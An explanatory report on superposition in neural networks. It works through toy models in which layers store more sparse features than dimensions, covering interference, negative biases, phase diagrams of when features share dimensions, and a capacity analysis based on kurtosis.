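# Superposition in toy models of neural networks: how networks store and compute more features than they have dimensions

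## What does it mean for a network to hold more features than dimensions?

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or a text contains French. The features' directions in the layer's activation space overlap, but the layer can still keep them apart because few of them are present in any one input. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the name for a pattern they found in an image classifier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, then produced it in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

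Superposition is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. When a network uses superposition, listing its neurons doesn't give a list of what it represents, as it would if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Elhage and colleagues also see a safety problem, because showing that no part of a network carries out some harmful behaviour would require a nearly complete list of its features.

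### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of a layer's m neurons form a vector, a point in m-dimensional space.

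According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own fixed direction in that space. Write fᵢ for the value of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent, and wᵢ for its direction. The activation vector for an input with n possible features is then approximately

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

When two features are present, their vectors add, and a more intense feature contributes a longer vector. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, but the map from feature values to activations must be linear. The most famous evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

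Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the feature "the text is in French" has the direction (1, 0) while "the text mentions a dog" has the direction (0, 1). If the French feature has value 1 and the dog feature has value 2, the activation vector is (1, 2). To read a feature back, we take the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For French this gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, the correct value. The dog feature doesn't affect this result because the two directions are perpendicular, so their inner product is zero.

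Now add a third feature, "the text mentions a date". The plane has no direction left that is perpendicular to both of the others. The same holds in any number of dimensions: m mutually perpendicular directions already span the space, so that every vector is a sum of multiples of them, and a vector perpendicular to all of them can only be zero. Dates must therefore overlap with something. Give them the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with a date, no French and no dog produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), and the readouts for French and dog come to 0.6 and 0.8 when both should be zero. This false signal is interference. For directions of length one, the readout of feature i is

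wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ,

the true value plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with feature i.

An error of 0.8 is very damaging, but errors can be much smaller in spaces with more dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but Olah and colleagues point out that it has room for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Directions picked at random will do, because two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√m, or about 0.01 when m is 10,000.

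Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. With 100 other features active at value 1, random errors of size 0.01 accumulate to about 0.1. With 10,000 active, they reach about 1, as large as the signal. So superposition also needs sparsity, meaning that each feature is zero on most inputs, which keeps k, the number active at once, far below n. Sparsity is plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads).

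Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and lean towards defining a feature as a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Features also don't have to be one-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that represents its next-token probabilities in a fractal pattern spread over several dimensions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argues that adding and scaling are the parts of the linear representation hypothesis that matter, and that a feature with several dimensions can satisfy both. The toy models in the rest of this report use one direction per feature.

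### Polysemantic neurons

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. Neurons without a simple meaning are common in language models too. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 neurons had an explanation that captured more than half of their variation.

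Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In the layer with only French and dogs, turning both directions by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). French text now raises both neurons, and a dog lowers the first and raises the second, so each neuron responds to two unrelated things. Yet the inner product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so neither feature interferes with the other, and turning the space back by 45 degrees restores the original code. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that superposition has to be defined by feature directions, whose inner products stay the same under any rotation, and not by the behaviour of individual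 neurons.

The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special (a "privileged basis") and encourages features to line up with them, but does not guarantee that they will. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list tilted perpendicular directions as one hypothesis for polysemantic neurons, and redundancy caused by noise during training as another. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds a case in which the task itself mixes the inputs. A small ReLU network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)² and taking the difference. Its neurons then respond to combinations of x and y, although the problem has only two quantities and they don't need to share space. The post acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. It suggests that superposition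 probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity seen in practice, but this has to be shown.

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both use the phrase "distributed representation", which causes a related confusion because it has two meanings. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates them with an example about shapes in four forms and four colours. Eight neurons, one for each form and one for each colour, can represent any of the sixteen combinations by switching on two neurons. This is composition, with eight features in eight dimensions. Four on-off neurons can also represent all sixteen combinations, because they have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each coloured shape. This is superposition at its most extreme. The layer cannot represent a red triangle and a blue square at once, and a later neuron cannot in general pick out "red" with a weighted sum.

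### A definition in two parts

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition that keeps these cases apart. Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, so that h = Wf. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: every feature in the set has a direction that is not perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set.
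- Recoverability: there is a single decoder ψ, a map from activations back to feature values, that achieves R² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

Here ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, and R² measures how well the decoder does on feature i:

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ).

The fraction compares the decoder's average squared error with the error of always guessing the feature's mean. Perfect recovery scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. The interference condition excludes the rotated code, and the recoverability condition excludes overlapping directions from which the values can't be recovered. Because the errors are averages over the data, a decoder can fail badly on a rare combination of features and still pass.

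Shi and colleagues note that a set of features can satisfy the definition even if it is no larger than m, the number of dimensions. For example, two directions at 60 degrees in a plane overlap, but a decoder can still recover both values exactly. To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, they propose also dividing the number of recoverable features by m and requiring the result to exceed one.

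The other looseness is that ψ can be any function. If the features are yes-or-no properties, a single neuron can store them with the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An activation of 13 can only be 8 + 4 + 1, so a decoder that writes the number in binary recovers every feature perfectly, however many there are, as long as the activation has enough digits. No one thinks a trained network stores its knowledge this way. A statement about how many features fit in m dimensions therefore means little unless we specify which decoders are allowed or how precise the activations are. Prieto and colleagues therefore separate features that some linear decoder can recover from those that require a nonlinear one.

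Their definition also doesn't require interference to be harmful. Overlap between features can be useful when they tend to occur together. For example, in a network that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences, the activity of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" correctly.

### Storing features and computing new ones

Everything so far concerns storage, where feature values go into a layer and a decoder recovers them. A network also has to compute features that its input did not contain in readable form. For example, it might need to compute "French and dog" from "French" and "dog". One ReLU neuron can do this for yes-or-no features, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. But computing every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

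In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) ask whether a layer can compute many functions with far fewer neurons than functions by letting each neuron take part in many of them. They call this computation in superposition, and distinguish it from representational superposition, in which the overlap serves only to get information through a narrow layer. They point out that the earlier toy models involve almost no computation. Showing that a network can store features in superposition doesn't show that it can compute in superposition, because a layer that computes has to produce new values with its own neurons, and interference in its inputs can corrupt those values.

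### Where the idea came from

Compressed sensing, which predates its use on neural networks, is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of weighted sums. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) traces the field to two papers of 2006, one by Donoho and one by Candès, Romberg and Tao. In *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candès and Tao showed that linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation, can reconstruct a sparse signal very accurately from a small number of random weighted sums. This is the recovery problem of the previous pages, with feature values as the signal and activations as the weighted sums. However, a compressed-sensing algorithm is given the directions and can run for as many steps as it needs, whereas a network layer has only one linear map and one nonlinearity to recover the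 values.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to learned representations in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. A word embedding gives "tie" a single vector, although the word can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that this vector is approximately a sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, each weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they fused pairs of unrelated words into artificial words, trained embeddings for them, and compared the results with the predicted sums. With the embedding method GloVe, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.91 for 1,000 fused pairs and 0.77 for 30,000. They then expressed each word's vector as a combination of a few of about 2,000 shared directions, called atoms of discourse, which correspond to topics such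 as clothing. Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial networks.

Olah and colleagues came to superposition by studying individual neurons in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Their explanation was that this saves the network a neuron, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. The observation could not establish how many features the layer held or how well they could be recovered, because nobody had a list of the features to check against.

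Researchers still face that difficulty in networks trained on real data, where they have to estimate the features with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues avoided it by inventing the features. Their inputs are lists of n numbers, each of them zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network they trained on these inputs only compresses the n numbers into m dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. Since each number is a feature by construction, the feature directions are the columns of the weight matrix, and researchers can check directly which of them overlap. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon reproduced the basic results. However, the method assumes both sparsity and the list of features, and Elhage and colleagues themselves found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

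## How can a small network read back more features than it has dimensions?

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained can rebuild more than m feature values from m numbers, though not perfectly, when its inputs are sparse enough. Its only nonlinear step is a ReLU on the output. Without that ReLU, the best it can do is keep m features and drop the rest.

### The model

The inputs are the sparse lists of invented feature values from the previous section, written here as x = (x₁, …, xₙ) instead of f. The values are independent of one another, and each is nonzero with probability p. The network multiplies the input by the matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions:

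h = Wx.

It then multiplies h by the same matrix transposed, adds a bias for each feature, and applies the ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

For a single feature this comes to

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ),

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ. Inside the brackets are the true value scaled by the squared length, the interference from the other active features, and the bias. Elhage and colleagues use W for both steps so that there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. They put a ReLU at the end because a real network would also apply a nonlinearity when it used the features for something.

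Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which reflects that some features matter more to a task than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to an image classifier that must distinguish many dog breeds. The loss has no term for directions or overlap, so any overlap in the trained network is there because it reduces the reconstruction error.

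### Twenty features in five dimensions

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions. They gave feature i an importance of 0.7^i, so each feature counts for 70% as much as the one before it. They trained one network without the ReLU and several with it, at different levels of sparsity.

Two numbers for each feature show what a network has stored. The length ‖wᵢ‖ is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)², where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, measures how much the other features overlap with it. The sum is zero if the feature has a dimension to itself.

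The linear network keeps the five most important features, in perpendicular directions, and drops the other fifteen. The bias is zero for each feature it keeps and, for each one it drops, the feature's average value, which is the best guess when nothing else is known. This is a reasonable use of five dimensions, since the dropped features have only about 17% of the total importance.

The ReLU network does the same when every feature is always active. As the inputs become sparser, it represents more features. The less important features start to share dimensions first, in pairs whose directions are exact opposites, while the most important ones initially keep their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the features overlap with others, some overlaps become positive, and negative biases appear. Elhage and colleagues found essentially the same pattern with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importance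 falling more slowly. *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive web page, lets readers retrain the 20-feature network with p anywhere from 1 down to 0.001.

A smaller network with five features and two dimensions is easier to picture. When inputs are dense, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. At p = 0.2, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and ignores the fifth. At p = 0.1, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

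### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

Without the ReLU, the model is a linear autoencoder, and it can do no better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves this limit for one hidden unit and any distribution of inputs. It also notes that using the same weights to encode and decode doesn't limit the model here, because the PCA solution already has that form.

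But we still need to know why overlap doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues adapted an analysis of linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, to write the linear loss, up to a constant factor, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)².

The first sum is called feature benefit, and it shrinks as more directions approach length one. The second sum, interference, squares the overlaps, so it penalises negative overlaps as much as positive ones. Sparsity doesn't appear in either sum. When the features are independent and equally sparse, changing p only multiplies the whole linear loss by a constant, so the best W stays the same.

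If all the importances are 1, the two sums add up to the squared distance between the matrix WᵀW and the identity matrix. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) studies the loss in this form. Perfect reconstruction requires WᵀW to equal the identity, which has rank n, but WᵀW has rank at most m because it passes through m dimensions. The loss is therefore at least n − m, however the directions are arranged.

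The minimum loss for three features in two dimensions is therefore 1. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles achieves this. Three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other give a loss of 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs has an inner product of −1/2 and contributes 1/4. Shortening all three directions to √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 lowers the loss to 1, the same as dropping a feature. When the features have unequal importances, dropping the least important one is better than storing all three.

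Golikov and colleagues show that gradient descent on the linear network can get stuck away from the PCA solution, depending on how large the initial weights are, so the result describes a well-trained network. The features the network keeps also don't have to line up with its hidden neurons. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that a linear autoencoder without regularisation learns the subspace spanned by the top principal directions, but not the individual directions.

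The argument also assumes that the features are uncorrelated. If two features always have the same value, a single dimension can store both with the weights (1/√2, 1/√2), and each linear readout is half of one plus half of the other, which is exactly right. Prieto and colleagues generalise this to larger sets of features. If the features vary together in at most m independent ways, a linear autoencoder with m hidden dimensions can reconstruct them all, because the interference supplies the part of each value that its own direction misses. They trained a linear network and a ReLU network on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same circle as the linear one. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead.

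### Two features in one dimension

In their survey, Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case in which the ReLU helps, which has two yes-or-no features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p = 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The two features have opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. With the biases at zero, the outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

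| Active features | Probability | h | Output | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for each. The expected total squared error is 2p² = 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. If the network instead gave the whole dimension to the first feature and always output zero for the second, its error would be p = 0.05, ten times as large. Always outputting the second feature's average instead of zero would reduce this slightly, to p(1 − p) = 0.0475. The opposite pair has a lower error than either alternative whenever p is below 1/3.

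For each feature, the squared error is p² = 0.0025 and the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.947. R² approaches 1 as p falls.

A linear readout of the same hidden value does much worse. Its best estimate of x₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and −0.45 instead of 0 when only the second is. R² is exactly 0.5 for each feature, and greater sparsity doesn't improve it, because the errors occur even when one feature is active alone. The total error is 0.0475, the same as for dropping a feature and guessing its average, as in the linear analysis.

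The vector h contains the information about both features, and only the readout differs. Researchers can test for a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor probe score doesn't show that the feature is missing from the layer.

### Three features in a plane

Three features can fit in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red has the direction (1, 0), green has (−1/2, √3/2) and blue has (−1/2, −√3/2). These unit vectors are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2.

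If only red is present, with strength t, the readouts before the ReLU are t for red and −t/2 for green and blue. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero and leaves t unchanged, so the network recovers the input exactly at any strength.

If red and green are both present with strength 1, each lowers the other's readout by 1/2, and the output is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The network identifies the right colours but halves their strengths. If one colour is at least twice as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears from the output. These errors come from the decoder, because when at most two colours are present, the point in the plane determines both strengths. A more elaborate decoder could recover them exactly.

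No decoder can recover the colours when all three are present with equal strength. The three directions add up to zero, so white light and darkness produce the same hidden vector. Other mixtures also share a hidden vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

### The loss, by number of active features

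In both examples the readout is perfect with one active feature and goes wrong with more. So it helps to split the expected loss according to how many features are active, as Elhage and colleagues do:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ.

Here Lₖ is the sum of the average losses for every possible choice of k active features, and the factor in front is the probability of each choice. With 20 features and p = 0.2, about 93% of inputs have two or more active features. At p = 0.01, 1.7% have two or more, 17% have exactly one, and the rest have none. Sparse training data therefore make L₀ and L₁ the main terms.

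L₀ is the loss on an empty input. The correct output is then zero everywhere, and the network outputs ReLU(bᵢ), so L₀ penalises positive biases and nothing else. In L₁ a single feature is active. When its value is 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The full L₁ averages the same kind of expression over values between 0 and 1. The first sum is again feature benefit, the gain from reproducing the active feature. The second is interference, the false signal on absent features.

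This loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the ReLU now acts on the overlap before it is squared. If wⱼ · wᵢ is negative and the bias is zero or below, the ReLU returns zero, which is the correct value for an absent feature. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active. With importances of 1, two opposite directions of length one add 2 to the second sum of the linear loss but nothing to the second sum here. The network can represent an extra feature without any loss from interference on these inputs, which explains why the first features to share dimensions do so in opposite pairs.

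The drawback appears in L₂ and the later terms, where absent features can receive interference from several sources at once and active features receive it too. A negative overlap harms an active feature because it lowers a readout that should be positive. If opposite pairs are perpendicular to one another, only a feature's own partner can interfere with it, and the two features in any given pair are active together with probability p². Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks often limit interference to small groups in this way, which makes compounding errors rarer.

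### What a negative bias does

In m dimensions, opposite pairs along perpendicular axes can hold at most 2m features, two per axis. With more features than that, some pairs must have a positive inner product. In a plane, for example, five directions around a circle are 72 degrees apart on average, so at least two are less than 90 degrees apart. One feature in such a pair produces a positive false signal on the other, and the ReLU by itself does not remove it.

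A negative bias lowers every readout by a fixed amount before the ReLU. The ReLU then sets any false signal smaller than that amount to zero. But the bias also lowers the true signal. Longer feature directions can make up for this loss when the signal is strong, but they also increase the overlaps between directions.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best direction length and bias for several arrangements of features in two hidden dimensions, with exactly one feature active per input. For four features in two opposite pairs, the length is 1 and the bias is 0. For five features in a pentagon, the length is 1.170 and the bias is −0.282. For six in a hexagon, the length is 1.321 and the bias is −0.618.

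In the pentagon, an active feature with value x produces 1.37x − 0.282 on its own output, because each feature's vector has length 1.170 and 1.170² ≈ 1.37. At x = 1 the output is 1.09, which is slightly too high. At x = 0.5 it is 0.40, which is slightly too low, and the ReLU sets it to zero when x is below about 0.21. The false signal on each of the two neighbouring features is 0.42x − 0.282. The ReLU removes this signal unless x is above 0.67, and it never exceeds 0.14. With length 1 and no bias, it would reach 0.31. The network therefore reduces false signals on other features, but it reproduces the active feature less accurately and loses its weak values.

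This is worthwhile because dropping a feature increases the loss more. For six equally important features in a plane, with one active at a time, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives a loss of 0.111 if the network stores four features as two opposite pairs and drops the other two. The loss is 0.069 if it stores five in a pentagon and drops one, and 0.048 if it stores all six in a hexagon.

In higher dimensions the bias works more like a threshold against noise. Suppose a layer has 400 dimensions and each feature has a random direction of length one. The overlap between two directions is then typically about 1/√400 = 0.05 in size. If ten yes-or-no features are active, their overlaps add noise of about 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16 to each readout. Readouts are near 0 for inactive features and near 1 for active ones. With a bias of −0.5, the ReLU sets nearly all the inactive features to zero and leaves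 the active ones at about 0.5. Multiplying W by √2 and the bias by 2 then doubles every output, which brings the active features back to about 1.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this kind of readout can identify exactly which features are active. For random inputs and suitably spread-out directions, it succeeds with high probability if the expected number of active features is at most on the order of m/log n. The total number of features matters because each inactive one is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. In the example above, roughly one inactive feature in 1,300 would still cross it. Their theorem covers yes-or-no features, which have no weak values that could fall below the threshold.

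### When many features are active at once

The argument from L₁ holds only if inputs with one active feature are common, but in a large layer they may almost never occur. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same ReLU model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time and active values between 0 and 2. The model still represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they plotted.

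Their explanation treats interference as random noise. The variance of the noise on a readout is the number of active represented features, times the average squared value of an active feature, times the average squared overlap between directions. If the network represents r features in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), which is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m. When the network represents all 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter, while active features average 1.

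Guo and colleagues then compare the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from representing it. Dropping a feature adds about p times its average squared value to the loss. Representing it causes two kinds of error, an inaccurate value on the few inputs where the feature is active and a false signal on the many where it isn't. A more negative bias reduces the false signal but makes the value less accurate. Both errors depend on the noise, so a wider layer reduces the loss from representing a feature but doesn't change the loss from dropping it.

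## When does training make features share dimensions?

A toy model can drop a feature, give it its own dimension, or make it share a dimension with others. The outcome depends mainly on how often features are active and how much each one matters. Elhage and colleagues mapped the three outcomes in networks with one more feature than dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

They used the ReLU model of the previous section with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability p that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then plotted whether the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first or occupied it alone. This plot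 is called a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure.

*Toy Models of Superposition* explains the diagram by comparing the losses of three fixed solutions, W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. The first two each drop one feature. If the network outputs a dropped feature's average value, the loss is that feature's importance times its variance. The variance is p/3 − p²/4 if the feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The third solution stores the features in opposite directions and makes an error only when both are active, which has probability p². Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6.

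| W | Second feature | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | dropped | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [0, 1] | has the dimension to itself | p/3 − p²/4 |
| [1, −1] | shares the dimension | (1 + I)p²/6 |

At p = 0.3, dropping the second feature is best if its importance is below 0.24, sharing the dimension is best between 0.24 and about 4.2, and representing only the second feature is best above that. At p = 0.1, sharing is best over the whole range of importances that Elhage and colleagues tried. If p is above 4/7 (about 0.57), sharing is never best, and the dimension should represent only the more important feature. This limit was 1/3 for the yes-or-no features of the previous section. It is higher here because two active features usually have different values, so they don't cancel completely.

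These formulas also explain why the change is sharp. Each loss varies smoothly with I and p, but the solution with the lowest loss switches where two of the curves cross. At p = 0.3 and I = 0.24, dropping and sharing both have a loss of 0.0186. As importance rises past this point, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope drops abruptly from 0.0775 to 0.015 per unit of importance. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues use the term loosely for any discontinuous change, since physicists define phase transitions for very large systems and this network has only two features.

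### Three features in two dimensions

With another dimension, the extra feature can have one to itself without forcing the network to drop anything. Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions for three features in two dimensions, where the first two features have importance 1 and the third has importance I:

- drop the third feature;
- drop one of the first two;
- pair the third feature with one of the first two, in opposite directions;
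- pair the first two with each other and give the third its own dimension.

The formulas from the one-dimensional case also apply here. Pairing the third feature, whose importance is I, with another gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, while pairing the first two gives a loss of p²/3. So the third feature gets its own dimension once its importance exceeds 1. The other two share a dimension when p is below 4/7, but when p is above 4/7, the network drops one of them.

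Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth solution, in which all three features share the plane. Their calculation therefore finds the best of the four solutions they considered, but other weights might do better.

### A fourth outcome

Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated the expected loss for every pair of weights in a model with two features and one dimension, and published the result as a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He left out the bias, treated the inactive part of each feature's distribution as a spike at zero, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over inputs where its argument is positive. The remaining integrals have exact solutions.

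Most of the minima he found resemble one of the three solutions in the table. But when both features are important and often active, there is another minimum in which the two weights are nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. The hidden value is then proportional to the sum of the two features, and the network outputs half of that sum for each, so its output doesn't show which of the two is active.

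With importances of 1, the confused solution has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposite pair's p²/3 whenever p is above 4/7. Without a bias, the network has to output zero for a dropped feature, so dropping one gives a higher loss of p/3. With a bias, the network can output the dropped feature's average instead, which reduces the loss to p/3 − p²/4, the same as the confused solution's. The confused solution is therefore better than dropping a feature only when the network has no bias.

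McGrath's loss surfaces also show that the best weights move smoothly between certain solutions as p changes, which explains a blurry area in the phase diagram near the point where the three regions meet. But the change from the opposite pair to the confused solution appears to be abrupt. For some settings the surface has two separate minima, and close to a phase change far fewer starting points can lead to the better one. A trained network may then end up with the worse solution, even though the formula for the lowest loss is correct.

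Shi and colleagues conclude that the boundaries hold only for a particular feature distribution, activation function and training objective. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Correlations between features also change which features share dimensions, as the next section describes. In networks trained to compute, the exponent of the loss changes this too.

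### Equal marginal benefit

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), by part of the same Redwood group, studies a model simple enough to solve for any number of features. It treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource divided among the features. A feature's capacity, Cᵢ, is the fraction of a dimension it occupies, from 0 for a dropped feature to 1 for a feature with its own dimension. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, the layer's number of dimensions.

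A network should give extra capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. At the best allocation, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by moving a little capacity from one to another. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its marginal benefit is above this common level even when it has a whole dimension, and 0 if its marginal benefit is below that level even when it has no capacity. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every allocation within the budget can be achieved by some set of directions.

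Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the benefit falls, dividing a dimension among several features makes sense. If it rises, extra capacity always helps most when it goes to the feature that already has the most, so each feature ends up with either a full dimension or none.

### Why sharing requires a kurtosis above 3

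To calculate these curves, Scherlis and colleagues gave the network a different task from reconstruction. The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to output a single number,

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²,

where vᵢ acts as the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons with m < n. Each one takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

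(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum measures the error in the network's response to each feature's square. The second comes from products such as x₁x₂, which are absent from the target but appear in the network's output when two directions overlap.

The number κ is the kurtosis of a feature. For a variable with mean 0, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square:

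κ = E[x⁴] / (E[x²])².

Fourth powers emphasise large values, so kurtosis is high when a variable is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Sparsity increases kurtosis. Take a feature that is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly between −a and a. Its average square is pa²/3 and its average fourth power is pa⁴/5, so

κ = (pa⁴/5) / (pa²/3)² = 9/(5p).

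A feature that is always active has kurtosis κ = 1.8. The kurtosis rises to exactly 3 when the feature is active with probability p = 0.6, to 18 at p = 0.1, and to 180 at p = 0.01.

If the network chooses the best length of wᵢ for a given capacity, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. So the marginal benefit falls as capacity grows if κ > 3, stays constant if κ = 3, and rises if κ < 3. Features therefore share dimensions only when their kurtosis exceeds 3, which for the sparse feature above means p < 0.6.

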